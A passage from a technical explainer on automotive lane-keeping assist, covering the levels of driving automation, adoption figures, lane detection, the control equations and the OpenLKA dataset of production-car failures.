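# Lane-keeping assist and the limits of rule-based and learned control

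## What lane-keeping systems do and how they are built

Lane-keeping systems help a driver stay in lane. A camera behind the windshield films the road ahead, software finds the lane markings in the images, and the car either warns the driver of a drift or steers to correct it. Drivers usually drift because they are distracted or drowsy, and they have little time to react. At 100 km/h, a car angled one degree away from its lane moves sideways at about half a meter per second. In a 3.6-meter-wide lane, a 1.8-meter-wide car that starts in the middle touches the line in just under two seconds.

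Carmakers have sold lane-keeping systems since the early 2000s, and the driver remains responsible for the car while using them. Most early systems ran on rules that engineers wrote by hand. In many cars, neural networks trained on examples have since replaced the hand-written rules for detecting lane markings, and in some cars they also determine the steering. This change affects what a car can do on a difficult road, how it fails, and what evidence could show that it is safe enough.

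### Four systems with similar names

Lane departure warning alerts the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration when the car approaches or crosses a lane marking. It does not steer, so the driver has to correct the car's course.

Lane-keeping assist (LKA) corrects the car's path itself. If the car is about to cross a line and the driver has neither signaled nor steered back, the system turns the front wheels slightly, or brakes the wheels on one side, until the car points back into its lane. The driver has to steer the rest of the time. If the driver took both hands off the wheel, the car would drift to one line, be corrected, and drift toward the other.

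Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of the lane. Many cars combine it with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down to hold a gap to the vehicle in front. This combination is called partial automation because the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times, with hands on the wheel in some models and off it in others. These definitions follow *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), a report on how widely these systems are fitted by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US road-safety regulator share data.

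SAE International (2024), the engineering body whose scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5, describes lane-keeping assist as temporary and lane centering as sustained. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) does not count momentary interventions as driving automation because they leave the driver's role unchanged. Warnings and lane-keeping assist are therefore Level 0. Lane centering alone is Level 1, and partial automation is Level 2. At Level 2 the system controls the car's motion, but the driver still has to notice and respond to everything else on the road, such as a stopped truck, and take over when the system cannot continue.

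Not everyone follows this usage. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration gives lane-keeping assist as an example of Level 1 in *Driver Assistance Technologies*, its guide for car buyers. This is hard to reconcile with the guide's description of Level 0, which covers momentary assistance and emergency interventions. The most likely explanation is that the name is used loosely. Honda, for instance, sells a "Lane Keeping Assist System" that helps to center the car. The name used in a brochure, or in some research papers, is therefore a poor guide to which system is meant.

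A car can also have several of these systems at once. A driver who switches off lane centering on a country road may still get a push from lane-keeping assist at the edge of the lane.

### From the camera to the driver's hands

The camera typically captures tens of images per second. Perception software reduces each image to a few numbers: where the left and right markings lie, which way they run relative to the car, and how sharply they bend. From these it calculates the lateral offset, the car's sideways distance from the lane center in meters, and the curvature, one divided by the radius of the bend. A bend with a radius of 500 meters has a curvature of 0.002 per meter. Many systems also assign a confidence value to each marking.

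The next step turns those numbers into a path. In lane centering, the path normally runs midway between the two markings. If one marking disappears, the software may keep a fixed distance from the other, and some cars can follow the vehicle ahead at low speed. Lane-keeping assist needs a less complete path because it only has to work out when the car will cross a line and which direction leads back into the lane.

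The controller compares the path with the car's current position and motion, then computes a steering request, either an angle for the wheels or a torque (a twisting force) for the steering. It sends this request to the electric power steering, whose motor also helps the driver turn the steering wheel in ordinary driving.

The motor and the driver act on the same steering mechanism, so the driver can feel the system's push and push back. A sensor in the steering column measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel. The power steering uses that measurement to set the level of assistance, and many lane-centering systems also use it to estimate whether the driver is holding the wheel. The estimate is rough because a relaxed driver on a straight road applies hardly any torque, so some cars add a camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes.

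An error early in this chain affects every later step, even when all the parts are in working order. If the perception software mistakes the marking of an exit lane for the edge of the through lane, the path will lead toward the exit, the controller will compute the right steering for that path, and the motor will steer the car toward the exit.

Such errors are more likely on some roads than others. SAE International lists the condition of the lane lines, bad weather, road curvature, road surface, and the car's speed and sideways acceleration among the factors that affect lane-keeping assist. It also warns that the system is not guaranteed to prevent a drift. Carmakers respond by limiting the operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and markings for which they design the system. Several Honda models, for example, have offered lane keeping only between 45 and 90 miles per hour.

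### The CAN bus

The camera unit, power steering, brakes and dashboard each have their own computer, often from different suppliers. These computers exchange data over the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), a shared pair of wires on which every unit receives every message. Each message starts with an identifier that indicates what it contains, such as the steering angle, but not who it is for, and each unit selects the identifiers it needs. When two units start to transmit at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first, so engineers give low numbers to urgent data. In the classic version of CAN, a message holds at most eight bytes, enough for a few measurements. Units resend important measurements many times a second.

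Eight bytes is far too little for a camera image. In many cars the images never leave the camera unit, which does the perception and steering calculation itself and sends only the results over the bus.

Researchers can connect a recorder to the car's data bus and log its speed, the torque from the driver, the steering request, whether the system was active and, in some models, the estimated line positions. They can use the log to tell whether the car lost the line or found it and steered too weakly, but they need video of the same moment to explain why detection failed. Carmakers seldom publish which bits stand for which quantity, so outsiders often work it out by, for example, turning the wheel and watching which numbers change.

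### Rules, learning and three ways to combine them

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. An image enters as a grid of brightness and color values. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the results on, and the last layer produces the answer, such as the position of the left lane line. Engineers choose the layout of the layers but not the individual weights.

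Training sets the network's weights. The training software runs the network on an example image, compares the output with the correct answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a great many examples. For a network that detects markings, the correct answer is usually a line that a person has traced on the image. For one that steers, it can be whatever a human driver did at that moment. Engineers control the examples and the measure of error, so they control the network's response to any particular scene only indirectly.

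Perception and control in a lane-keeping system can each be rule-based or learned, and a car can use a different approach for each.

In older designs, engineers wrote both the detection program and the steering formula. A typical detection program marks the places in the image where brightness changes sharply, then searches for lines that pass through many of those places. The formula then calculates the steering from the car's position relative to the lines. When a car drifts right on a dry highway at noon, with fresh white paint on dark asphalt, its distance to the right-hand line falls below a preset value and the system steers left. An engineer could trace every step in the code. After rain and under a low sun, the same road is full of bright edges that are not paint, such as wet seams of tar, and the program will find too many lines or the wrong one.

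A system with learned perception and rule-based control replaces the detection program with a network but keeps the steering formula. On a wet evening with half-worn markings, a network trained on many wet evenings can still estimate the line's position well enough to use, and the formula then steers exactly as it would on the dry highway. Engineers can still inspect the formula and calculate what it will do with any given input, but they can only find out where the network's estimates go wrong by testing it.

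An end-to-end policy is a single network that goes from camera images to a steering command or a planned path, with no hand-written driving rules in between. On a narrow residential street with no center line and a delivery van parked at the curb, a system that follows markings has nothing to follow, but an end-to-end policy can produce a path around the van and back because the human drivers in its training examples drove that way. If the car passes too close to vans, engineers have no rule to correct, so they have to change the examples or the training and then check that nothing else got worse. The boundary with other designs is somewhat blurry, because a network that outputs a path still needs a controller to follow it, and that controller may be an ordinary formula.

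The remaining pairing, hand-written perception with learned steering, has little to recommend it. Perception is the part that is harder to write by hand.

### From luxury option to standard equipment

The first production system in Europe was a warning that the US company Iteris developed for the Mercedes Actros truck. It appeared in 2000 and played the sound of a rumble strip on the side toward which the truck was drifting. Systems that steer soon followed in Japan, where Nissan offered lane-keeping support on the Cima in 2001 and Honda's 2003 Inspire could supply up to 80% of the steering torque needed to hold the lane on a highway. In North America, the Iteris warning came to Freightliner trucks in 2002, and the Infiniti FX became the first passenger vehicle there with a warning in 2004. In 2007 Infiniti added a version that pulled the car back by braking individual wheels. Mercedes combined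 steering assistance with adaptive cruise control on the 2013 S-Class, and Tesla released Autopilot in 2015.

For about a decade these remained features of expensive cars. Then they spread fast, as the figures from PARTS for new vehicles in the United States show:

| Model year | Lane departure warning | Lane-keeping assist | Lane centering | Partial automation (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
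| 2017 | 32.6% | 24.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 2019 | 62.1% | 49.6% | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| 2021 | 79.4% | 69.3% | 42.5% | 26.5% |
| 2023 (built by July) | 92.5% | 86.3% | 53.9% | 33.8% |

The data cover nine carmakers with about 80% of the US market. Tesla is not one of them, so the table has no Level 2 cars in the year of Autopilot's release. The carmakers decided which of their vehicles met the definitions, without any performance test, so the table counts cars that have a feature but does not show how well it works. PARTS has no newer count. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), its study of crashes, still uses model years 2015 to 2023.

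The European Union has required lane keeping on all new cars and vans since July 7, 2024, according to The Sofia Globe's *EU’s new rules on vehicle safety to come into effect* (2024). The United States has no such requirement. NHTSA had planned to add lane-keeping assist to the technologies it recommends in its new-car ratings for model year 2026, but it delayed the change to model year 2027 (NHTSA, 2025).

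China has adopted Level 2 most widely. In July 2026, Guo Shougang, an industry ministry official, put Level 2's share of passenger cars at 70.5% for the year so far, according to People's Daily Online's *L2複合運転支援機能の乗用車への普及率が70.5％に* (2026). About half of those cars, 34.2% of the total, could also follow a navigation route under the driver's supervision. Gasgoo's *Combined Driving Assistance Penetration Hits 70%; Huawei Qiankun Exceeds 90%* (2026) confirms that the ministry's figure refers to new cars. The Chinese figure is roughly double the American one, but the latter is three years older and excludes Tesla.

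The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body that works with insurance data, estimates in *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) that 28% of vehicles already registered in the US had lane departure warning, with or without steering, in 2023, and that 5% had adaptive cruise control with lane centering. The institute later forecast shares of 54% and 24% for 2029, according to the National Safety Council, a US nonprofit. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old. Crash records from any given year therefore come mostly from older cars, and any lane keeping those cars have is often an early version.

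## A conventional lane-keeping system, from camera image to steering torque

At 100 km/h, a car whose camera takes 30 images a second travels just under a meter between images. The system has to turn each image into a steering request by about the time the next one arrives. A conventional system computes this request with hand-written equations, even if a neural network finds the lane markings.

### Finding the markings

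*Robust Lane Detection from Continuous Driving Scenes Using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) summarizes most hand-written detectors as edge detection followed by line fitting. *Real time Detection of Lane Markers in Urban Streets* (Aly, 2014) describes one such program in full. The program first warps the image into a view from above, in which the lane lines run parallel instead of converging toward the horizon. A filter then picks out bright stripes about three inches wide on a darker background, and the program discards all but the strongest 2.5% of the result. Next, it adds up the remaining values in each column of the image. A column with a high total probably contains a line.

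The program picks a few bright points at random around each of these columns, fits a curve through them, and scores how much of the bright material the curve covers. It repeats this with other points and keeps the curve with the best score. This method, called RANSAC, handles stray points better than fitting a single curve to all the points, because every stray point would pull that curve to one side.

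Aly tested the program on 1,224 hand-labeled frames from four drives through city streets. It found 96% of the boundaries of the car's own lane while processing 50 images a second. On one drive, though, it made 38 false detections for every 100 real boundaries. For much of that drive the street had no painted line on the right, and the program detected the curb as a line. Aly reasonably does not count this as a real problem, since a curb does bound the lane. But the program also detected false lines at stop lines, crosswalks and passing cars.

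A bigger weakness is that the filter accepts anything narrow, bright and nearly straight, and on a wet road that includes things other than paint. *VPGNet* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) notes that detectors built on edges, color or texture lose accuracy in bad weather and poor light.

Neural networks replaced the filter, the threshold and the search for columns. Unlike edge detection, they can also learn to infer the position of a line that isn't visible, using training images on which people have traced the lines. In *Spatial As Deep*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017) built a dataset called CULane from 133,235 frames, extracted from more than 55 hours of driving in Beijing. Where a car hid a line or the paint had worn away, they traced it anyway, judging its position from the rest of the scene.

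Pan and colleagues also changed the network to suit long, thin shapes by passing information from row to row and column to column within the image. A clear stretch of line near the car then helps the network estimate where the line runs further up, where a truck covers the paint. This raised the F1 score from 63.2 to 71.6. F1 combines the share of real lines that the detector finds with the share of its reported lines that are correct, and 100 is perfect. For each of four lines, the network produces a map of the probability that each pixel belongs to that line. The program then takes the most probable point every 20 rows and joins the points with a smooth curve.

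Lee and colleagues gave their network a different kind of context by training it to find the vanishing point, where the lanes appear to meet in the distance, along with the markings. The F1 score for single white lines, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.27 to 0.42 at night and from 0.31 to 0.42 in heavy rain, but fell from 0.55 to 0.49 on dry days.

Labeling every pixel wastes computation on the many pixels that contain no lane. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) surveys the alternatives. Some networks divide the image into coarse cells and choose one cell per row for each line. Others start from preset lines, called anchors, and predict how far each has to shift at each height in the image. A third group outputs the coefficients of a curve, which is compact, but a small error in one coefficient can move the far end of the line.

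Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GFSR*, use anchors, starting from 192 candidate lines. Their results on CULane, next to those of the 2017 network, show where nine years of work have helped:

| Scene in CULane | F1, Pan and colleagues (2017) | F1, Wang and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| Curve | 64.4 | 77.7 |
| Night | 66.1 | 76.6 |
| No visible line | 43.4 | 55.4 |
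| All scenes | 71.6 | 81.5 |

In these scores, a line counts as found if it overlaps the traced one by at least half, with both drawn as strips 30 pixels wide. When Wang and colleagues require an overlap of three quarters, the overall score drops from 81.5 to 65.0, so many of the lines counted as found are only roughly in the right place.

An edge detector outputs no line when it finds too few bright pixels, but a network that has learned to fill in hidden lines may output a plausible line where there is none. The confidence score for each line is meant to flag such errors for the later steps, but in the existing design that Wang and colleagues examined, the correlation between the score and the line's geometric accuracy was only 0.40, where 1 would be perfect. The network had been trained to score whether a line exists, so it could give a high score to a real line that it placed half a meter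 off. Adding a second output trained on geometric accuracy raised the correlation to 0.69.

### From pixels to meters

The steering equations need distances in meters. On a flat road, simple geometry supplies them. If the camera sits at height h above the road and has a focal length of f pixels, a point on the road that appears n rows below the horizon lies at a distance of

d = f·h / n

With a camera 1.3 meters up and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a marking 130 rows below the horizon is 10 meters away, one 26 rows below is 50 meters away, and one 25 rows below is 52. A single row of pixels therefore changes the calculated distance by eight centimeters at 10 meters and by two meters at 50. The same geometry gives the sideways position, so a line that appears 36 pixels left of center at a distance of 50 meters is 1.8 meters to the left.

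The calculation depends on knowing where the horizon is. If braking tips the nose down by half a degree and the software does not correct for it, the marking at 50 meters moves up by about nine rows, and the formula puts it at 75 meters. The 36 pixels then become 2.7 meters instead of 1.8, and the lane seems to widen with distance. Hills have a similar effect. He and colleagues point out that the projection can give a wrong lane on a slope even when the detector has marked every line in the image correctly. Newer networks estimate the height of the road along with the lines, which removes the flat-road assumption, but the distances then depend on what the network learned in training.

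Most systems then reduce the lane to four numbers. Kim, Quan and Chung (2023), in *K-SMPC*, give the usual form, a cubic polynomial:

y(x) = C₀ + C₁x + C₂x² + C₃x³

Here x is the distance ahead of the car and y is the sideways position of the lane center at that distance, positive to the left. C₀ is the lateral offset, and C₁ is the heading error, the angle between the car and the lane in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). The curvature at the car is 2C₂, and it changes along the road at a rate of 6C₃. Suppose a car is half a meter right of center, points 0.0144 radians too far right, and is in a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 meters. Then C₀ is 0.5, C₁ is 0.0144 and C₂ is 0.001, and the lane center 40 meters ahead is about 2.7 meters to the left.

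A cubic suits roads because designers usually let a bend tighten gradually along a clothoid, a curve whose curvature grows in proportion to distance. According to *Multi-Lane Perception Using Feature Fusion Based on GraphSLAM* (2017), a cubic approximates a clothoid closely enough for heading angles of up to about 15 degrees. Kim and colleagues note that C₂ and C₃ describe only the road, while C₀ and C₁ depend on how the car moves. Steering can therefore change only C₀ and C₁, the offset and the heading error.

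*Lane Keeping Assist with Lane Detection*, a worked design from the engineering software maker MathWorks, finds the lane center by shifting each boundary 1.8 meters toward the middle and averaging the two results. The average is weighted by the strength of each detection, so a faint line influences the path less than a clear one.

### Smoothing the estimates and bridging gaps

Lane estimates from single images fluctuate from one image to the next. *Building a Winning Self-Driving Car in Six Months* (2018), which describes an experimental car called Zeus, reports that curves fitted to one image at a time were too unreliable to steer by. The Zeus team used the standard remedy, a Kalman filter.

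For each quantity, the filter stores an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. When a new image is due, it first predicts the value. It then compares the prediction with the measurement and moves part of the way toward it:

new estimate = prediction + G × (measurement − prediction), with G = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the squared typical error) of the prediction, and R is the variance of the measurement. If the filter predicts an offset of 0.50 meters with a typical error of 5 centimeters, and the camera then measures 0.60 meters with a typical error of 10 centimeters, G is 0.2 and the new estimate is 0.52 meters.

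The Zeus team predicted that the lane would look the same in the next image, apart from random variation. They justified this by the car's low speed and the camera's high frame rate. On a highway, it helps to include the car's own motion. For example, if the car is drifting at 0.4 m/s, its offset should grow by 1.3 centimeters from one image to the next.

The same filter keeps estimating the lane's position when the detector finds nothing. It makes its prediction and skips the correction, as *Robust Lane Tracking with Multi-mode Observation Model and Particle Filtering* (2017) describes, and the uncertainty grows with each image without a detection. If only one line disappears, the system in *Advances in centerline estimation for autonomous lateral control* (2020) can estimate its position for a short time from the lane width, which its filter also tracks.

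The software has to stop estimating the lane's position if it goes too long without detecting a lane. *Ego-Lane Analysis System (ELAS)* (2018) turns its filter off after ten consecutive images without a lane and turns it on again after ten consecutive images with one. At 30 images a second, ten images take a third of a second, during which a car at 100 km/h covers about nine meters. A longer wait would keep the filter running through more gaps in the paint, but the car would also steer by an old estimate for longer.

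A Kalman filter reduces random errors but doesn't correct consistent ones. If the detector follows a seam of tar one meter from the true line for ten images, the estimate from a filter with G fixed at 0.2 ends up 89 centimeters off. Engineers can set the filter to reject any measurement far from its prediction, but it will then also reject the new lines at the start of a construction zone, where the lane really has shifted.

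### The steering law

To turn a lane model into a steering angle, the controller needs to know how the car responds to its front wheels. The usual description is the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers with Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation* (2026) states it in its simplest form. The rear axle moves in the direction ψ in which the car points, at speed v, and the direction changes at the rate

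dψ/dt = (v / L)·tan δ

where L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles, and δ is the angle of the front wheels. The angle between car and lane changes the offset in turn: at 27.8 m/s (100 km/h), a heading error of 0.0144 radians moves the car sideways at 0.4 m/s. Steering therefore acts on the offset only indirectly, and a controller that looked at the offset alone would tend to swing from side to side.

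A common control law has this form:

δ = Lκ + k_v·v²·κ + k₁C₀ + k₂C₁

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples below |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Angle of the front wheels, positive to the left | Calculated |
| L | Wheelbase | 2.845 m |
| κ | Curvature of the lane, 2C₂ | Depends on the road |
| v | Speed | 27.8 m/s |
| k_v | Extra steering needed because the tires slip sideways in a bend | 0.0076 rad per m/s² |
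| C₀ | Offset of the lane center from the car | Measured |
| C₁ | Heading error | Measured |
| k₁ | Steering per meter of offset | 0.005 rad/m |
| k₂ | Steering per radian of heading error | 0.4 |

The two terms with κ are the feedforward part, which gives the angle that would hold the car in a steady bend if nothing disturbed it. The terms with C₀ and C₁ are the feedback part, which corrects the remaining error. *The effects of four-wheel steering on the path-tracking control of automated vehicles* (2024) explains that a car needs both because feedforward can predict the angle for a given bend but cannot correct a car that starts off-center or meets a gust of wind. In *State of the Art*, Wei, Pfeffer and Edelmann relate this division to a model of human driving in which drivers steer in anticipation of the bend ahead and separately correct their deviations.

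The wheelbase is that of the car simulated in *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). A formula in *Fair and Safe* (2025) gives k_v from that car's mass, axle positions and tire stiffness. The gains k₁ and k₂ are illustrative, chosen so that this car returns to the center without swinging past it.

In a bend with a radius of 500 meters at 100 km/h, the geometric term Lκ is a third of a degree and the tire term adds two thirds, so the front wheels turn by one degree. If the camera underestimates the curvature by 10%, the feedforward angle is a tenth of a degree too small. If the offset term has to supply the difference, the car settles about 35 centimeters from the lane center. A larger k₁ would reduce this offset but pass more of the camera's noise on to the steering wheel.

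A crosswind or a sloping road surface causes a similar steady error. Many controllers therefore add a term that accumulates the offset over time and keeps increasing the correction until the error is gone. This makes the feedback a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which Wei and colleagues describe as common in commercial vehicles.

Bijinepalli, Tambolkar and Midlam-Mohler (2026), in *Integrated Design and Validation of a Robust Lane Centering Controller*, tested a controller with feedforward and feedback paths in simulation, at speeds up to 65 mph. They added noise modeled on data from a real camera and did not filter it. The car stayed within 35 centimeters of the lane center, with a steering torque of no more than 3 newton-meters. However, they recorded the camera's noise under controlled conditions, where its errors were normally distributed, unlike the errors caused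 by a tar seam.

Another widely used rule, pure pursuit, picks a point on the path ahead and steers the car along the arc that leads to it. The steering angle is δ = arctan(2L·sin α / l_d), where l_d is the distance to the point and α is the angle between the car's heading and the line to the point. The main setting is l_d. A short distance causes quick, jerky corrections, and a long one makes the car cut corners.

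When the steering request is a torque rather than an angle, a second controller compares the actual steering angle with the desired one and adjusts the torque until they match. This takes time. In *Nonholonomic dynamics and control of road vehicles* (2021), the wheels lag behind the command on a road of varying curvature, so the tracking error never quite disappears. One remedy in that paper is to base the feedforward term on the curvature slightly ahead of the car.

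### What model predictive control adds

The control law above responds to the present error and one value of curvature. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a few seconds ahead. At each step, the controller uses the bicycle model to predict where different sequences of steering commands would take the car. Engineers set penalties for being off center, pointing the wrong way or steering sharply, and the controller picks the sequence with the lowest total penalty. It carries out only the first command, then repeats the calculation with the next image.

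This lets the controller start turning before a bend begins. The MathWorks design looks three seconds ahead, or 83 meters at 100 km/h. Looking further ahead helps less and less. *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control* (2023) found that, for a lane-keeping controller at 30 m/s, most of the gain came from the first seven time steps.

MPC can also take limits into account while it plans. A simple controller calculates a steering angle and then caps it at the maximum, but MPC searches only for sequences of angles that stay within the maximum and keep the car in its lane. Bujarbaruah and colleagues used this to handle a steering system with a small, unknown misalignment. Their controller narrows down the misalignment as it drives and plans for every value that is still possible. They prove that if the controller can satisfy all its limits at the start of a bend, it can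 continue to do so, but only while the curvature stays constant. When the curvature changes, the controller is allowed to exceed the limits at a heavy penalty. Planning for every possible curvature instead would have forced the car to drive very slowly.

That proof applies to the car's position relative to the modeled lane. If the camera has detected the wrong line, MPC will plan a smooth path along it.

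### When the system is allowed to steer

A separate set of rules determines whether the steering request reaches the motor. One rule requires the car's speed to be within a set range, as on the Honda models mentioned earlier. The others vary by maker.

According to Toyota's owner's manual, its lane departure system works only when the lane is at least about three meters wide, the turn signal is off, the bend is not too sharp, and the driver is not accelerating hard, braking hard or turning the wheel far enough to change lanes. If the system detects only one side of the lane, it works only on that side. It can use a curb, a guardrail or the edge between asphalt and grass in place of a painted line. Toyota's lane centering system, Lane Tracing Assist, works only when the lane is between three and four meters wide and adaptive cruise control is on.

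Most of these rules are guesses about what the driver wants. A turn signal, a firm turn of the wheel or sudden acceleration suggests a deliberate lane change. On the cars that Mazda's *System Operation* covers, steering abruptly, pressing either pedal or using the turn signal cancels the assistance. It resumes automatically once the system finds the lines again, which can take up to five seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 139 meters in that time. Mazda also offers an "early" setting that steers sooner but does not start until the camera has found both lines.

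Drivers often change lanes without signaling, so they must be able to overrule the system by hand. MathWorks notes that a real system would let them do so by applying enough opposing torque to the wheel. Its simplified design instead switches control between the driver and the controller. The controller takes over when the car comes within one meter of a boundary and returns control when the driver is steering within the lane again. If the engineer raises this distance to two meters, the car is always close enough to a boundary that the controller steers all the time. In the simulation, this change kept the offset within 10 centimeters, compared with half a meter before. Lane-keeping assist and lane centering can therefore share a controller and differ only in the activation rule.

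### A drift at 0.4 m/s

Suppose a car 1.8 meters wide is traveling at 100 km/h in the middle of a straight lane 3.6 meters wide. The driver glances at a phone, and the car begins to drift right at 0.4 m/s. The turn signal is off, the driver applies almost no torque to the steering wheel, and the camera has detected both lane lines.

The system estimates when the car will reach the line. Wei and colleagues give the simplest formula:

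t = d / (v·sin ψ)

where d is the distance to the line and ψ is the angle between the car and the line. The product v·sin ψ is the drift speed, so at first t is 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25 seconds. If engineers have set the trigger at one second, the system intervenes when the gap has shrunk to 0.4 meters. With a drift twice as fast, it would intervene at 0.8 meters. A trigger based on distance alone would give the same gap in both cases and half the time in the second.

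At the trigger the car is half a meter right of center, so C₀ is 0.5, and C₁ is 0.0144. The road is straight and the feedforward terms are zero. The control law gives

δ = 0.005 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.0144 = 0.0083 radians

This is just under half a degree to the left at the front wheels, or about seven degrees at the steering wheel in a car with a typical 15:1 steering ratio. It produces a sideways acceleration of 0.7 m/s², which the driver would notice as a gentle pull. With these gains, the simple model predicts the following:

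| Time since the drift began | Gap to the right-hand line | State of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.90 m | Drifting right, system waiting |
| 1.25 s | 0.40 m | System starts to steer left |
| 2.1 s | 0.26 m | Drift stops |
| 4.25 s | 0.54 m | Moving left at 0.15 m/s |

A steering delay of 0.2 seconds would let the car drift about eight centimeters farther, but it would still be inside its lane. If the system stops steering at 4.25 seconds and the driver is still looking at the phone, the car will continue to the left and reach the other line about eight seconds later. A better rule is to wait until the car is parallel to the lane, then reduce the torque gradually so that the wheel does not go slack in the driver's hands.

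### How fast a system can take a bend

In a bend, the limit is often sideways acceleration. A car that follows a circle of radius R at speed v accelerates toward the center at a = v²/R. If the system may use no more than a given a, the highest speed at which it can hold the lane is

v = √(a·R)

If lateral acceleration is limited to 3 m/s², which is close to what regulations permit, a car can take a bend with a radius of 250 meters at up to √750 = 27.4 m/s, or about 99 km/h. For a radius of 150 meters, the limit is √450 = 21.2 m/s, or about 76 km/h.

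A car that enters the 150-meter bend at 99 km/h needs 5 m/s² of lateral acceleration. If the controller limits it to 3 m/s², the car follows a curve with a 250-meter radius instead of 150. Starting from the middle of the lane in the earlier example, it touches the outer line after about 26 meters, in less than a second. This can happen even when the camera measures the bend perfectly, so better detection would not help. The car has to slow down beforehand, or the driver has to steer. The torque limit can take effect even earlier. *OpenLKA* (2025), a study of production cars, found that their systems may lack the torque to hold the lane in sharp bends.

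### What hand-written control can and cannot handle

An engineer can work out by hand what this controller will do. For example, an error of 10 centimeters in the measured offset changes the steering by 0.0005 radians at any point in the lane. The same inputs always give the same command, as they do in a trained network. Hand-written rules make it easier to show that a design meets its requirements. Bijinepalli and colleagues linked each requirement to automated tests, so when a test fails, the engineers know which requirement may not be met.

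Hard limits are easy to add, but their usefulness depends on where they are set. The MathWorks controller limits the front wheels' steering angle to 0.5 radians (29 degrees). At 100 km/h this limit has no effect, because the tires would lose grip at a much smaller angle. The design by Bijinepalli and colleagues more usefully caps torque at 3 newton-meters, which a driver can overcome with a force of about 16 newtons at the rim of a typical steering wheel.

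All of this assumes that there is one lane and that the four coefficients describe it. When both lines disappear, the filter can keep estimating the lane briefly before the system has to hand back control. At an exit, the right-hand line may bend away while the left one continues. If the apparent lane widens from 3.6 to 7.2 meters, its midpoint moves 1.8 meters to the right, and a controller that follows the midpoint steers toward the barrier between the two roads. In a construction zone, the old white lines may remain next to the new ones, with both pairs clear enough for a high confidence score, and the steering law has no term for which pair is valid.

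Engineers can reply that a rule could cover each of these cases. If the lane suddenly widens, the system could follow the line on the side away from the exit. If yellow and white lines conflict in a country that marks construction zones in yellow, it could follow the yellow ones. A map can supply what the camera lacks, such as the number of lanes, the position of the exit and the radius of a bend still out of sight, which would let the car slow down in time. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes maps as a source of structure that complements the camera, particularly for how lanes connect where they merge or divide.

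The reply is strong for permanent features. A highway exit stays where it is for decades, and a maker can restrict lane centering to roads it has mapped. The reply is much weaker for construction zones, where last month's map still shows the old lanes without marking them as uncertain. The car then needs another rule to determine which is wrong when the map and the camera disagree. According to Zhao and colleagues, maps are moving from fixed references toward continuous updating from the road. Neural networks do much of that updating, so the extra rules come to depend on learned perception where the old map fails.

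## OpenLKA: how production lane keeping fails on real roads

Carmakers seldom share logs of how their lane-keeping systems perform on difficult roads, so outside researchers have collected their own. In May 2024 a group at the University of South Florida began recording *OpenLKA*, a public dataset with 389 hours of driving in about 60 car models. Three drivers supplied 323 of those hours, mostly around Tampa, in 19 rented models. They used lane keeping except where it drifted badly or shut off. The other 66 hours came from volunteers around the world who use openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai, though a person was steering for much of that time.

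Despite its name, the dataset mainly shows failures of lane centering, not of lane-keeping assist in the narrower sense.

A comma 3X, a small computer with cameras that sits behind the windshield, films the road and logs the car's CAN messages up to 100 times a second. It only reads these messages, so the factory system keeps control. Besides speed and steering data, the researchers could decode the lane-line detections from the car's own camera for Toyota, Honda, Volkswagen and Tesla, but not for Ford and Kia.

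GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, labeled the weather, light, traffic and condition of the lane markings in the video. The researchers gave it each frame with the ones before and after it, so that a windshield wiper in one frame would not hide the road. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' hand labels more than 85% of the time on 2,000 images. When the labels differed, GPT-4o often rated the scene as worse than the researchers did. They consider this a useful bias for safety work, but it could inflate the share of failures that appear to happen on worn markings.

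### Openpilot as the measuring instrument

None of this gives the car's true position in its lane. A survey-grade measurement would need laser scanners or a detailed map of every road, so OpenLKA uses openpilot's estimates to evaluate the factory system's steering. While the factory system steers, openpilot's neural network, trained on recorded driving, estimates the distance to each lane line and the curvature of the road.

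As a check, OpenLKA compares the rate at which openpilot's estimated offset changed with the car's measured sideways speed. The two matched closely, which is good evidence that openpilot follows movement within the lane. But the comparison is little help in detecting constant errors, because if every estimate were 15 centimeters too far left, the rate of change would be the same.

A bigger problem is that openpilot's camera views the same road through the same windshield as the factory camera, so rain, glare and missing paint can affect both systems at once. If both systems misidentified a tar seam as the lane line, the log would show a well-centered car, and the failure would never enter the dataset. Disagreement between the two systems is easier to detect, but it doesn't show which one was wrong.

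### What counts as a failure

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, used the dataset to study failures. They calculated the car's deviation from the lane center as

deviation = (d_left + d_right) / 2

The two distances have opposite signs. If the left line is 2.2 meters away (−2.2) and the right line is 1.4 meters away (+1.4), their average is −0.4, and the car is 0.4 meters right of center. On nearly straight roads where openpilot detected the lines with more than 90% confidence, the deviation stayed within 0.2 meters.

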